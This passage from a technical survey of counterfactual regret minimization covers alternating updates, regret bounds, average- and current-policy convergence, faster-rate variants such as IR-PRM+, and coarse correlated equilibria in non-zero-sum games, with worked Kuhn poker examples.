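Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the average overall regrets. Player 1's average policy covers rounds 2 to T + 1, and player 2's covers rounds 1 to T. Burch and colleagues state the relation as an upper bound, and Li and Huang point out that it holds with equality. The expression in square brackets is player 1's improvement from one update.

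In the example, player 1 switches from 1 to 0 when player 2 is picking 1, which reduces player 1's payoff from 1 to 0. Switching from 0 to 1 doesn't change the payoff, because player 2 is picking 0. The average improvement is therefore −1/2, which accounts for the exploitability of 1/2.

The identity also holds for the first alternating round of Kuhn poker. Player 1's regret against the uniform opponent is 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8. Player 2's regret against player 1's new policy is 1/3 − (−1/2) = 5/6. Player 1's improvement is 3/8, so the exploitability of player 1's new policy and player 2's uniform policy is 3/8 + 5/6 − 3/8 = 5/6. Adding the two best-response payoffs directly also gives 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6.

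The improvement theorem rules out the sequence in the example, because a regret-matching update never lowers the player's payoff against the policy it was computed from. The average improvement is therefore zero or more, so exploitability is at most the sum of the two average regrets, as with simultaneous updates. This restores the 1/√T rate for uniform averages in both CFR and CFR+ (the paper prints √t, which is how total regret grows).

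CFR+ weights its average by the round number, so its proof needs another step. Burch and colleagues treat round t as if it had happened t times. They reuse a lemma by Tammelin and colleagues that bounds each state's regret over the lengthened sequence by TΔ√(|A|T), where |A| is now the largest number of actions at any state. The sequence has T(T + 1)/2 entries, and the weighted improvements are still zero or more, so the exploitability of the weighted average is at most

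2|S|Δ√(|A|/T)

where |S| is the number of information states of both players. This is the bound that the original paper had claimed.

Farina and colleagues considered the gap more a theoretical problem than a practical one, because programs had used alternation widely without trouble. But they suspected it might explain some erratic behaviour they had seen when combining alternation with other regret-minimising algorithms. An algorithm without an improvement theorem has no guarantee that the extra term is harmless.

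### Why alternation is faster

The identity also suggests why alternating updates helps, since any improvement by player 1 reduces exploitability. But the regrets also differ between the two schedules, and the identity does not give the size of the difference.

Li and Huang compared simultaneous and alternating updates, using the truncated totals and weighted averages of CFR+, on 47 matrix games, in which each player makes a single choice, and three game trees: Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and a version of liar's dice with 1,024 information states. After 20,000 rounds on the matrix games, exploitability was typically 41 times as high with simultaneous updates as with alternating ones. After 10,000 rounds on the game trees, the ratio was 119 in Kuhn poker, 321 in Leduc hold'em and 8 in liar's dice.

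On typical matrix games, lower regrets reduced exploitability by a factor of about 8, and the improvement term reduced it by a factor of about 4. The improvement term therefore accounts for a substantial part of the speedup, but lower regrets account for more, and the identity does not explain why the regrets are lower.

A popular explanation is that alternation works like optimism. Optimistic algorithms add a guess of the next regret to the totals before they choose a policy. Under alternation, player 2 sees the policy that player 1 will actually use next, which looks like a perfect guess. To test this, Li and Huang gave player 2 the same information in both of two algorithms and changed only how player 2 uses it:

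- Under alternation, player 2 adds the regret against player 1's new policy to the stored totals.
- Under one-sided prediction, player 2 adds the regret against player 1's old policy to the stored totals. The regret against the new policy counts only towards the choice of the next policy, and player 2 then discards it.

They ran both algorithms on a family of matrix games in which player 1 receives *a* if both players choose their first action, 1 if both choose their second, and −1 otherwise. For 60 values of *a* between 1.05 and 4, exploitability was 5 to 154 times as high under one-sided prediction as under alternation, with a median of 28.7. The median ratio on the 47 matrix games was 33. So having the new information is not enough to reproduce the speedup.

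The difference comes from the size of the stored totals. If player 2 has totals of 30 and 20 and the new regrets are +0.2 and −0.3, the probability of the first action rises from 0.600 to 0.605. With totals of zero, the same regrets would raise it to 1. In the family of 60 games, player 2's totals under alternation summed to between 37 and 60, so the policy moved slowly around the equilibrium. Under one-sided prediction, the totals stayed below 0.01, and player 2 kept jumping between always choosing one action and always choosing the other.

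Li and Huang tested three more explanations. The numbers below are typical exploitabilities on the 47 matrix games, divided by that of alternation.

| Explanation | Test | Ratio to alternation |
|---|---|---|
| Alternation uses fresher information | 1% of player 2's regret comes from player 1's old policy | 2.6 |
| | 100% comes from the old policy (simultaneous updates) | 41 |
| | Player 2 sees player 1's policy 16 rounds late | 1,408 |
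| Alternation damps the changes in policy | Each new policy contains 0.1% of the old one | 1.7 |
| | Each new policy contains 20% of the old one | 20 |
| Alternation works like prediction by both players | Both players predict that their last regret will recur | 0.13 |

The freshness test confirms that fresh information matters, since even 1% old information makes performance noticeably worse. It rules out only the idea that alternation is a simultaneous update with slightly fresher information, whose advantage fades gradually. The damping test shows that extra damping does not help, but alternation may still have a damping effect of its own.

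Prediction by both players works through a different mechanism from alternation, because its advantage depends on the game. It beat alternation on most of the matrix games and by a factor of 14 in Kuhn poker, but its exploitability in Leduc hold'em was 32 times that of alternation. It also fell behind alternation on matrix games with nearly redundant payoffs, where alternation still beat simultaneous updates. Combining alternation with prediction typically reduced exploitability about 8,300-fold compared with simultaneous updates, against about 42-fold for alternation alone and 260-fold for prediction alone.

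Li and Huang prove the separation from one-sided prediction only in part. Their theorem covers the family of two-by-two games and assumes that player 2's alternating policy eventually stays away from the extremes. Under that assumption, if one-sided prediction returns to an extreme policy infinitely often, it keeps moving a fixed distance away from the alternating policy. In runs of 200,000 rounds, the assumption held and the extreme policies kept recurring for all 60 values of a, but Li and Huang have not proved either.

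Liar's dice partly broke the experimental pattern. Li and Huang had preregistered that they expected the large gaps from Leduc hold'em to persist there, but they did not. One-sided prediction was only 1.9 times worse than alternation on the main version, 2% better on a larger one and 9% worse on the largest.

It is also unproved that alternation gives a better rate than simultaneous updates. On the matrix games, exploitability under alternation fell roughly as T^−0.82 between 20,000 and 200,000 rounds, faster than the guaranteed T^−0.5. It is an open question whether the truncated rule can guarantee a rate of 1/T with alternating updates. Li and Huang also list the sign of the improvement term in game trees as measured rather than proved, but Burch and colleagues had already proved that it is never negative for CFR and CFR+.

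## What the average policy guarantees in two-player zero-sum games

Each CFR update improves a policy against an opponent who may already have changed, so the payoffs of the current policies may not converge. CFR's convergence theorem applies instead to the average of all the policies produced. The proof first shows that a player with low counterfactual regret at every information state has low overall regret. It then shows that if both players have low overall regret, their average policies are close to equilibrium.

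### From local regrets to overall regret

A player's overall regret is the total the best single policy would have earned over all rounds, minus the total the player earned. Computing it directly would mean comparing every possible policy, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of information states. CFR tracks only the regrets at each information state, which is enough because the overall regret can be computed from them.

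In round t, let π′ be any policy that player i might have used instead of π_t, with the opponent's policy unchanged. Let G(s) be the amount by which the counterfactual value of s rises if player i switches to π′ at s and at all later states.

1. The switch changes the value of an action a at s only through the player's later decisions. It therefore adds Σ_{s′} G(s′) to qᶜ_t(s, a), where the sum runs over the player's possible next states after a.

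2. The new value of s is the average of these new action values under π′. Subtracting the old value vᶜ_t(s) gives

 G(s) = Σ_a π′(s, a) r_t(s, a) + Σ_a π′(s, a) Σ_{s′} G(s′)

3. The same formula applies to each G(s′), then to the states after s′, and so on to the last decisions. Each substitution multiplies a later state's regrets by the probability that π′ takes the action leading there. The product of these probabilities is η′_i(s), the player's own reach probability under π′.

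4. Adding up G(s) over the player's first decisions gives the gain in the whole game:

 u_i(π′, π_{-i,t}) − u_i(π_t) = Σ_s η′_i(s) Σ_a π′(s, a) r_t(s, a)

The gain from switching to π′ therefore equals the reach of π′ times its expected counterfactual regret, summed over all the player's information states. This equality holds whether π′ is better or worse than π_t. The performance difference lemma in reinforcement learning is a similar identity for a single agent.

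The policy π′ is the same in every round, so its probabilities stay outside the sum when the gains of all T rounds are added:

total gain = Σ_s η′_i(s) Σ_a π′(s, a) R_T(s, a)

This step needs counterfactual values. Simply summing regrets based on q-values would not give the gain, because each regret would first have to be multiplied by that round's η_-i(s), which changes with the opponent's policy.

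The overall regret is the largest total gain that any π′ achieves. No reach probability exceeds 1, and no average of regrets exceeds the largest of them, so

overall regret ≤ Σ_s max(0, max_a R_T(s, a))

Zinkevich and colleagues proved this bound in the paper that introduced CFR, by induction with an inequality at each step. The proof does not use regret matching, so any rule that keeps the regrets at each state small also keeps the overall regret small.

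### The bound in Kuhn poker

Player 1's best single policy for the first two rounds of Kuhn poker is to pass and then fold with the jack, bet with the queen, and pass and then call with the king.

| State | Cumulative regret: pass; bet | Largest regret | Reach under the best policy | Regret of its action | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 5; 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Q | 1; 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
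| K | 1; 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jpb | 2; −10 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Qpb | −10; 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Kpb | −30; 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Sum | | 21 | | | 17 |

The overall regret is 17/24, below the bound of 21/24. We can check the regret directly from the payoffs. The best single policy would have earned 1/2 over the two rounds, while player 1 earned 1/8 in the first and −1/3 in the second, for a total of −5/24. The regret is therefore 12/24 + 5/24 = 17/24.

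The bound is too high by 4/24 for two reasons. It counts the regret at Qpb, but a policy that bets the queen never reaches Qpb. It also counts both the regret for betting at K and the regret for calling at Kpb, although no policy can gain both in full. With the king, betting has the higher regret at the first decision, but passing is better overall because it can lead to Kpb, where the regret is large.

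Player 2 acts only once in a hand, so its own reach is 1 at every state and the bound is exact. Player 2's overall regret is 13/24.

### Why the average weights policies by reach

Suppose player i picks one of the T rounds at random before the hand, then plays the whole hand with that round's policy. Against any opponent, this mixture earns the plain average of what the T policies earn. The convergence proof relies on this property, but the mixture is awkward to store because it requires all T policies.

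Harold Kuhn proved that in games with perfect recall, a single policy that randomises separately at each information state can replace any mixture of policies without changing the player's own contribution to the probability of each outcome. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem in this form and notes that it fails for players who forget what they have done.

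The mixture makes all of player i's moves leading to s with probability (1/T) Σ_t η_{i,t}(s), and it makes those moves and then takes a with probability (1/T) Σ_t η_{i,t}(s) π_t(s, a). Dividing the second number by the first gives the average policy:

π̄_T(s, a) = Σ_t η_{i,t}(s) π_t(s, a) / Σ_t η_{i,t}(s)

The average therefore weights each policy at s in proportion to η_i, the probability that the player's own moves would lead there. CFR weights the regrets by η_-i, the other factor of the reach probability.

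At Jpb in Kuhn poker, the weights for the first two rounds are 1/2 and 0. In the first round, player 1 passes the jack half the time and, after a bet, folds it half the time. In the second round, player 1 bets every jack, so its policy of always folding at Jpb doesn't affect the average. After two rounds, the average policy at Jpb is still uniform, as it is at Qpb and Kpb. A plain mean would fold the jack (1/2 + 1)/2 = 3/4 of the time. In the third round, player 1 passes the jack with probability 5/8 and always folds it to a bet, so the average probability of folding rises to (1/4 + 5/8)/(1/2 + 5/8) = 7/9.

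After two rounds, the plain mean happens to be the better policy. Player 2's best response earns 7/24 against it and 3/8 against the weighted average, because the plain mean already includes more of the sensible folds and calls. But no theorem protects the plain mean, and it can do much worse. Suppose that player 1 has used two policies equally often with the king:

- One passes, then calls a bet.
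- The other bets, and would fold if it ever faced a bet at Kpb.

Against an opponent who always bets after a pass and always folds to a bet, the first policy earns 2 and the second earns 1, for an average of 3/2. The reach-weighted average also earns 3/2, because it passes half the time and then always calls. The plain mean earns only 3/4, because it passes half the time and then folds half of those kings, although neither original policy ever folds a king in play.

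A program can avoid the weighted formula by storing each round's policy in sequence form, as the products η_i(s) π(s, a). *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) uses a version of CFR that produces these products each round. The plain mean of the products over all rounds is the average policy in sequence form. For folding at Jpb, the products are 1/4 and 0, so their mean is 1/8. Dividing this by player 1's mean reach of Jpb, 1/4, again gives 1/2.

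### From low regret to equilibrium

Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the players' average overall regrets under simultaneous updates, and let π̄₁ and π̄₂ be their average policies. The link between regret and equilibrium, often called the folk theorem, rests on a fact that the analysis of alternating updates already used: the best single policy in hindsight is a best response to the opponent's average policy. The reason is that π̄₂ earns the same as the mixture of player 2's policies, so any fixed policy π′ of player 1 earns u₁(π′, π̄₂) on average over the T rounds. The same holds for player 2. With simultaneous updates the players' average payoffs cancel, which leaves

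 exploitability of (π̄₁, π̄₂) = ρ₁ + ρ₂

Exploitability is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. If both average regrets are below ε, exploitability is below 2ε. Neither gain can be negative, so each is below 2ε and the average policies form a 2ε-equilibrium. In *Alternative Function Approximation Parameterizations for Solving Games*, D'Orazio, Morrill and colleagues (2020) state the theorem with a separate ε for each player and halve the sum of the gains when they report exploitability.

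For the first three rounds of Kuhn poker, the equation gives these values:

| Rounds | ρ₁ | ρ₂ | Exploitability of the average policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/8 | 13/24 | 11/12 ≈ 0.92 |
| 2 | 17/48 | 13/48 | 5/8 ≈ 0.63 |
| 3 | 13/36 | 13/72 | 13/24 ≈ 0.54 |

Computing the best responses directly gives the same result. After two rounds, player 1 can earn 1/4 against player 2's average policy, and player 2 can earn 3/8 against player 1's, for a total of 5/8. Player 1's average regret rises slightly in the third round, so a player's average regret does not have to fall every round.

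The derivation also works for an average that weights rounds unequally, provided the regrets carry the same weights. Plain CFR keeps equally weighted regrets low, so the theorem covers its equally weighted average. Tammelin and colleagues found that weighting round t in proportion to t improved the average in CFR+ but made it worse in CFR. Their convergence theorem for linear weights applies only to CFR+.

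### How many rounds a given accuracy needs

Regret matching keeps every cumulative regret below Δ√(|A|T). Adding up this local bound over the information states of both players and dividing by T gives

exploitability ≤ |S|Δ√(|A|/T)

where |S| counts both players' information states and |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them. To bring exploitability below ε, it is therefore enough to run

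T = |A| × (|S|Δ/ε)²

rounds. Halving ε quadruples T. Kuhn poker has 12 information states, a payoff range of 4 and two actions, so an exploitability of 0.01 needs at most 2 × (12 × 4/0.01)² ≈ 46 million rounds.

Zinkevich and colleagues prove a much better bound for poker. The regrets at an information state cannot exceed Δ times the probability that chance deals the player those cards. Since all the betting is public, one can group the states that share a betting sequence and differ only in the cards. The chance probabilities within each group add to 1, so the group contributes no more to the bound than one state with the full payoff range. Kuhn poker has four such groups: player 1 acts at the start or after a pass and a bet, and player 2 acts after a pass or after a bet. Replacing 12 with 4 reduces the required number of rounds to about 5.1 million.

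A deck of 13 cards would have the same bound, because the betting would be the same. Each round would take longer, but the number of rounds that guarantees a given accuracy would not change.

Even this bound is pessimistic. After three rounds it allows an exploitability of 16√(2/3) ≈ 13, while the actual value is 0.54.

### Against an opponent who does not change

If only one player learns, the average is unnecessary, because that player's payoff never falls and the current policy does at least as well as the average of all rounds. The regret bound implies that after T rounds, the current policy's payoff is within |S_i|Δ√(|A|/T) of a best response's, where |S_i| is the number of the player's own information states. This result is derived here from two published theorems rather than quoted from a paper, and it also holds for CFR+.

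For example, averaging only slows player 1 down if player 2 always uses the uniform policy in Kuhn poker. Player 1 reaches a best response after a single update and earns 1/2 in every later round. The average policy still includes the first-round policy, which earned 1/8, so it earns 1/2 − 3/(8T), or about 0.496 after 100 rounds.

Classical policy iteration reaches the exact optimum in finitely many steps, whereas this argument only bounds the remaining gap. The argument also fails when the opponent is learning, because the player's payoff can then decrease.

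### Poker in 2007 and 2015

Zinkevich and colleagues tested the theory on simplified versions of two-player limit Texas hold'em, with sampled iterations. They kept all the betting and varied the number of groups of similar hands, called buckets:

| Buckets per betting round | Game states | Iterations | Hours | Exploitability (millibets per hand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.45 billion | 100 million | 33 | 3.4 |
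| 6 | 27.7 billion | 200 million | 75 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 276 billion | 750 million | 261 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1,646 billion | 2 billion | 326, on four processors | 2.2 |

A millibet is a thousandth of the small bet, the fixed bet size in the first two betting rounds. A player who always folds loses 750 millibets a hand. The largest version had over 10¹² game states, about a hundred times as many as the largest game solved before it.

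The program did far better than the worst-case bound guarantees. Once a sequence of buckets is fixed, the players can reach 6,378 information states, one for each betting situation. With three actions and a payoff range of 48 small bets, the poker bound requires about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ full sweeps to guarantee the accuracy that the program reached, and the general bound requires about 1.2 × 10²⁴. In its 2 billion sampled iterations, the program visited each game state about 22 times on average.

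The exploitability figures apply only inside each simplified game, because a best response in full hold'em took too much computation to find at the time. An opponent who distinguishes hands that the buckets merge could win more. Zinkevich and colleagues therefore also played the programs against each other in the full game. The ten-bucket program beat the five-bucket one by 20 millibets a hand and won all its other matches. The eight-bucket program beat all four entrants in the bankroll event of the 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition.

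Eight years later, the program Cepheus used no buckets. Tammelin and colleagues merged only hands that differ by an irrelevant exchange of suits, which still left more than 10¹³ information states. The regrets and average policy would have filled 262 tebibytes (TiB), so they rounded the numbers, compressed them to 10.9 TiB and stored them on disk. One machine handled the first two betting rounds and sent probabilities to others, which solved 110,565 separate subgames and sent back counterfactual values. The run of CFR+ took 900 core-years.

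The final policy's exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game, averaged over the two players. The unit is the same as in 2007, since the small bet equals the big blind in limit hold'em, but this figure covers the full game. Tammelin and colleagues call the game "essentially solved" because a person could not reliably distinguish the policy from an exact equilibrium in a lifetime of play. Exploitability is the loss to an actual best response, so the figure does not depend on the convergence theorem.

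Each round has since become much faster in smaller games. Kim and Sandholm's matrix version of CFR's sweep runs up to 3,413 times as fast as OpenSpiel's C++ version, compared with about 204 times for Kim's 2024 version. The method solves a given game faster but does not necessarily make larger games solvable.

### Faster rates

Other algorithms have had a better guarantee than CFR's 1/√T since the early 2000s. The mirror-prox method and the excessive gap technique reduce exploitability in proportion to 1/T, so ten times the accuracy takes ten times as many rounds instead of a hundred times as many. No method that averages its policies equally can improve on 1/T in the worst case. But in practice, variants of regret matching usually converged faster on large games.

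The leading variant, predictive regret matching⁺ (PRM⁺), combines the truncated regret totals of CFR+ with the prediction that the latest regrets will recur. It converges quickly on most benchmarks, but its rate can be as slow as 1/√T even in a game where each player has three actions.

Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, trace the problem to the vector of totals getting shorter. In regret matching, the new regrets are at right angles to the positive totals, so the totals never get shorter. With prediction, the policy is no longer proportional to the stored totals, so the new regrets need not be at right angles to them and the totals can shrink. Suppose the totals are 3 and 4, with a length of 5, and the last values of the two actions were 1 and 0. PRM⁺ adds its guess to the totals and plays each action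 half the time. If the same values occur again, the regrets are +1/2 and −1/2, and the stored totals become 3.5 and 3.5, with a length of 4.95. Shorter totals make the policy react more strongly to each new regret, which makes it harder for the opponent to predict.

The repair adds the predicted values to the totals, then subtracts the same number from every total to keep the length at 5. In the example, both totals become 3.54. The player again uses each action half the time, but now adds only the prediction error, which is zero if the values recur. The length therefore never decreases, and the method still has no step size to tune.

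This is enough to keep both players' total regrets below a constant, however many rounds they play:

1. Each player's regret is at most a term that grows with the errors in the predictions, minus a term that grows with the square of how far the player's own policy moves after each prediction.
2. One player's prediction errors are at most proportional to the other player's movement.
3. The two regrets add up to T times the exploitability, so their sum cannot be negative. If the policies moved too much in total, the squared terms would outweigh the others and make it negative. Total movement is therefore limited, and so are the errors and the regrets.

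Dividing a constant by T gives an exploitability of order 1/T. To get accurate enough predictions, Zhang and colleagues evaluate the game twice per round, first at a provisional pair of policies and then at the pair the players use.

The extension to CFR uses the decomposition of overall regret. Let π* be an equilibrium. If each player alone had switched to π* in every round, the sum of their two payoffs would have been at least zero, which is what their actual payoffs summed to. So the sum of the local regrets, weighted by each player's own reach under π*, is nonnegative, and this replaces step 3. This bound limits movement at a state only if the weight there is positive, so the theorem requires an equilibrium in which each player's own moves reach all of that player's information states.

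Kuhn poker meets this condition. For any α below 1/3, player 1 passes every card with positive probability and so reaches all three second decisions, while player 2 acts only once. A game fails the condition if every equilibrium rules out an action that leads to further decisions. The constant grows as the smallest of these reach probabilities shrinks, so the better rate may take many rounds to appear.

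Two papers from late 2026 remove the second evaluation. Sullins and Kash (2026), in *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction*, use the previous round's values as the prediction. The error then depends on everything the opponent changed since the last round, but the negative term in step 1 covers only part of that change. Sullins and Kash prove that the rest can be large only when the opponent's totals grow, and this growth slows as the totals get longer. This gives a rate of 1/T for simultaneous and alternating updates, and for CFR under the same condition on reach.

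Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, show that the totals may even shrink. They halve the prediction in PRM⁺ and prove a rate of 1/T in matrix games with alternating updates. Their proof relies on a regret bound that, among fixed multipliers of the prediction, only one half satisfies for every sequence of values. The theorem does not cover game trees, but on 15 of them the CFR version needed fewer rounds and less time than the version with full predictions in most comparisons.

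The table compares the guarantees for equally weighted averages.

| Method | Updates | Rate | Games covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR with regret matching | simultaneous or alternating | 1/√T | all two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall |
| Zhang and colleagues | simultaneous, two evaluations a round | 1/T | matrix games, and trees that meet the reach condition |
| Sullins and Kash | simultaneous or alternating | 1/T | the same |
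| Nguyen and colleagues | alternating | 1/T | matrix games |

The constants in the three faster rates depend on the game. *Minimax Alternating Regret for the Experts Problem and Online Convex Optimization* (2026) gives a more explicit guarantee for a relative of Hedge in matrix games. It proves that, with alternating updates, the average policies come within order log(d)/T of equilibrium, where d is the number of actions.

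PRM⁺, with full predictions and alternating updates, still has no general convergence guarantee, even in matrix games. Yet its CFR version has had the best results on most benchmark games. It is also the equilibrium solver in Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, a chess variant with hidden information.

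## What the average policy does not guarantee

The convergence theorem applies only to the exploitability of the average policies in a two-player zero-sum game. It gives no guarantee for the current policies, for games that are not zero-sum or have more than two players, or for play at information states that the average policies never reach.

### The current policy can cycle

In weighted rock-paper-scissors, plain regret matching never brings the current policies close to equilibrium. Suppose both players start from the uniform policy and update simultaneously. The game is symmetric, so they always have the same totals and the same policy. Each cell below lists rock, paper and scissors in that order.

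| Round | Cumulative regrets before the round | Policy of both players | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0; 0; 0 | 1/3; 1/3; 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3; 0; −1/3 | 1; 0; 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/3; 1; −7/3 | 1/4; 3/4; 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | −5/12; 5/4; −25/12 | 0; 1; 0 | 2 |
| 7 | −41/12; 5/4; 11/12 | 0; 15/26; 11/26 | 15/13 |

Both players stay with paper in rounds 5 and 6, until scissors has a positive total.

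Each player earns 0 in every round, so the regret of an action is simply its value against the shared policy. The equilibrium mixture of 1/4 rock, 1/2 paper and 1/4 scissors also earns exactly 0 against every policy. The totals therefore always satisfy

1/4 R(rock) + 1/2 R(paper) + 1/4 R(scissors) = 0

and can never all be positive. So from round 2 on, the policy leaves out at least one action, unless all the totals return to zero and it becomes uniform again. Against a policy that leaves out an action, an opponent can always gain at least 1/4. Exploitability is therefore at least 1/2 in every round, however long the players continue, while the average policies converge to the equilibrium.

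The truncated totals of CFR+ do not obey this equation, but the current policies can still fail to converge. *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2023) tests several methods on a game with three actions per player and a single equilibrium. After 100,000 rounds, exploitability was still around 0.1 for the truncated rule, with either simultaneous or alternating updates, and for PRM⁺ with simultaneous updates. Only PRM⁺ with alternating updates converged.

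Cai and colleagues also prove that the truncated rule converges if the game has a strict equilibrium, where each player's policy is the only best response to the other's. A strict equilibrium never randomises, so the result does not apply to Kuhn poker, where player 2 has to bluff with a jack a third of the time. Even so, in the work that solved limit hold'em, the current policy of CFR+ could be better in practice than the average policy.

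### Variants whose current policies converge

Researchers distinguish two guarantees for current policies. Last-iterate convergence means that the exploitability of the current policies goes to zero. Best-iterate convergence means only that the lowest exploitability in any round so far goes to zero, so a program has to measure exploitability to know which policies to keep.

The truncated rule is unstable when the totals are small, because even a small regret can then change the policy completely. In 2023 Gabriele Farina and co-authors proposed two variants that keep the sum of each player's totals at 1 or more and multiply the regrets by a small step size. One variant evaluates the game twice per round, and the other uses the last regret as a prediction of the next one.

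Cai and colleagues prove that the current policies of both variants converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum matrix game. The lowest exploitability in T rounds is of order 1/√T, but the current policy has no guaranteed convergence rate unless the program restarts the algorithm each time the distance between consecutive policies has halved. With restarts, the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round (linear convergence). However, the safe step size depends on the payoffs.

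Zhang and colleagues' method, IR-PRM⁺ (IR stands for "increasing regret"), avoids the step size by shifting the predicted totals so that their length never decreases. Sullins and Kash prove that under IR-PRM⁺, with one evaluation per round and either update schedule, the squared exploitabilities of all the current policies add up to a finite number C. They show that the totals stop growing and that the policies move less and less. If a prediction hardly moves a player's policy, the player has little to gain by switching to another policy.

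The finite sum implies both best-iterate and last-iterate convergence. At least one of the first T rounds must have an exploitability of √(C/T) or less, so the best iterate converges at a rate of 1/√T. The terms of the sum must also go to zero, so the last iterate converges, but possibly very slowly. For example, the sum would still be finite if exploitability were 1/k in round 2ᵏ and almost zero in all other rounds.

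For CFR, these results need the same reach condition as the 1/T rate for averages. Kuhn poker would no longer meet it if player 1 could first pay 5 chips to play the hand at a second table. No equilibrium would include that payment, so player 1's equilibrium moves would never reach the six information states at that table, and the proof would not bound the regret there. Zhang and colleagues leave games in which no equilibrium meets the condition as an open problem.

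A policy can converge to the set of equilibria and still keep moving within that set. In Kuhn poker, player 1 has one equilibrium policy for each α between 0 and 1/3. These policies form a line segment, and the current policy could get ever closer to the segment while continuing to move along it. Nguyen and colleagues show that in matrix games the current policy converges to a single equilibrium under both alternating IR-PRM⁺ and their own method, which halves the prediction in PRM⁺.

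Whether the current policies of the half-prediction method converge depends on the update schedule. Nguyen and colleagues add a fourth action to rock-paper-scissors that is worse than the other three against every reply, solely to move the players away from the uniform policy. The first simultaneous update takes both players to probabilities of 2/5, 3/10 and 3/10 on the first three actions, and they never use the fourth again. They then circle around the equilibrium, and exploitability stays at or above about 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 in the long run. With alternating updates, the same method converges to the equilibrium in this game.

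Two papers explain why IR-PRM⁺ often converges at a linear rate. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026) studies the version with two evaluations per round and simultaneous updates. The inverse of the length of the totals acts as a step size. In every matrix game, the length grows to a finite limit, so the step size also converges, and the policies converge to a single equilibrium.

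The linear rate also requires a unique equilibrium and a final step size that is small enough relative to the payoffs. The step size times the largest singular value of a matrix must be below 1. This matrix contains the payoffs between the actions that the equilibrium uses, with the value of the game subtracted from each payoff. Li and Huang tested 216 random games and could determine the limit numerically in 184, all of which met this step size condition.

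The growth of the totals also gives a measure of progress that takes little computation. Near equilibrium, the squared length grows each round by an amount proportional to the squared exploitability. A similar quantity tracked exploitability closely enough to reduce the number of best-response calculations by a factor of 126 in Kuhn poker and 64 in Leduc poker.

*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (Li and Huang, 2026) extends the analysis to one evaluation per round. The limit on the scaled step size is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 with simultaneous updates and 2/3 with alternating ones. At best, the error shrinks by a factor of √2 per round. In 16 runs with alternating updates, the step size settled between the two limits. When Li and Huang restarted runs with step sizes in that range, the policies moved away from equilibrium under simultaneous updates and converged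 under alternating ones.

The table compares the guarantees for current policies.

| Method | Updates | Converges to | Proved rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variants with a step size (Cai and colleagues) | simultaneous | one equilibrium | 1/√T for the best iterate, linear with restarts | matrix games |
| IR-PRM⁺, two evaluations (Li and Huang) | simultaneous | one equilibrium | linear, under the two conditions | matrix games |
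| IR-PRM⁺, one evaluation (Sullins and Kash) | either | the set of equilibria | 1/√T for the best iterate | matrix games, and trees that meet the reach condition |
| IR-PRM⁺, one evaluation, and half prediction (Nguyen and colleagues) | alternating | one equilibrium | 1/√T for the best iterate | matrix games |

No linear rate is proved for game trees, although the current policies of IR-PRM⁺ appeared to converge linearly in the poker and dice games that Zhang and colleagues tested.

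### Games that are not zero-sum

In one game, two players each choose A or B. Both receive 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. If they alternate between both choosing A and both choosing B, each earns 3/2 per round on average. A player who had always chosen A would have averaged 1, and one who had always chosen B would have averaged 1/2, so neither player has any regret.

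Under the average policies, each player chooses A half the time. If the players choose independently, their choices match only half the time, and each earns 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 1 = 3/4. A player who switches to always choosing A earns 1, a gain of 1/4. The average policies are therefore not an equilibrium, even though neither player has positive regret.

The zero-sum proof fails because the payoffs no longer cancel. In any two-player game, a best response to the opponent's average policy still earns what the best fixed policy would have earned over the rounds. Adding up what both players could gain by switching away from the average policies gives

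total gain = ρ₁ + ρ₂ + (average total payoff during play) − (total payoff of the average policies)

In a zero-sum game the last two terms are both zero. In the coordination game the sum is −1/2 − 1/2 + 3 − 3/2 = 1/2, which is 1/4 for each player.

If the players' payoffs always sum to within δ of zero, the last two terms contribute at most 2δ, so average policies remain close to equilibrium in nearly zero-sum games. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Gibson, 2013) bounds the worst-case performance of average policies in two-player games of this kind. The bound helps explain the success of "tilted" poker programs, which researchers made more aggressive by running CFR on games that were not zero-sum. Some of these programs could beat top professionals at two-player limit hold'em.

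Low regret does guarantee that the joint record of play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a referee draws a pair of policies at random from a known distribution and tells each player their own part, and no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the referee and use one fixed policy.

The record of T rounds defines such a referee, who picks a round at random and gives each player their policy from that round. The most a player could gain by ignoring this referee is exactly their average overall regret. If every player's average regret goes to zero, the record therefore approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in any game with any number of players. The players' separate average policies show how often each player chose A, but not that both chose A in the same rounds. As D'Amico-Wong and colleagues note, CFR guarantees only this weaker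 kind of equilibrium in general, and finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally hard.

Regret matching would not alternate in this game. Against a uniform opponent, A is worth 1 and B 1/2, so both players switch to A after the first round and stay there. Because the two players always receive the same payoff, this is a potential game, meaning that one function tracks what every player gains by switching. Li and Huang's paper on alternation cites a proof that the truncated rule converges in two-player potential games, while plain regret matching may need exponentially many rounds.

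### Dominated actions and more than two players

A coarse correlated equilibrium can include plainly bad play. Gibson gives an example in which player 2 receives 0 whatever happens, and player 1's payoffs are:

| | Player 2: a | Player 2: b |
|---|---|---|
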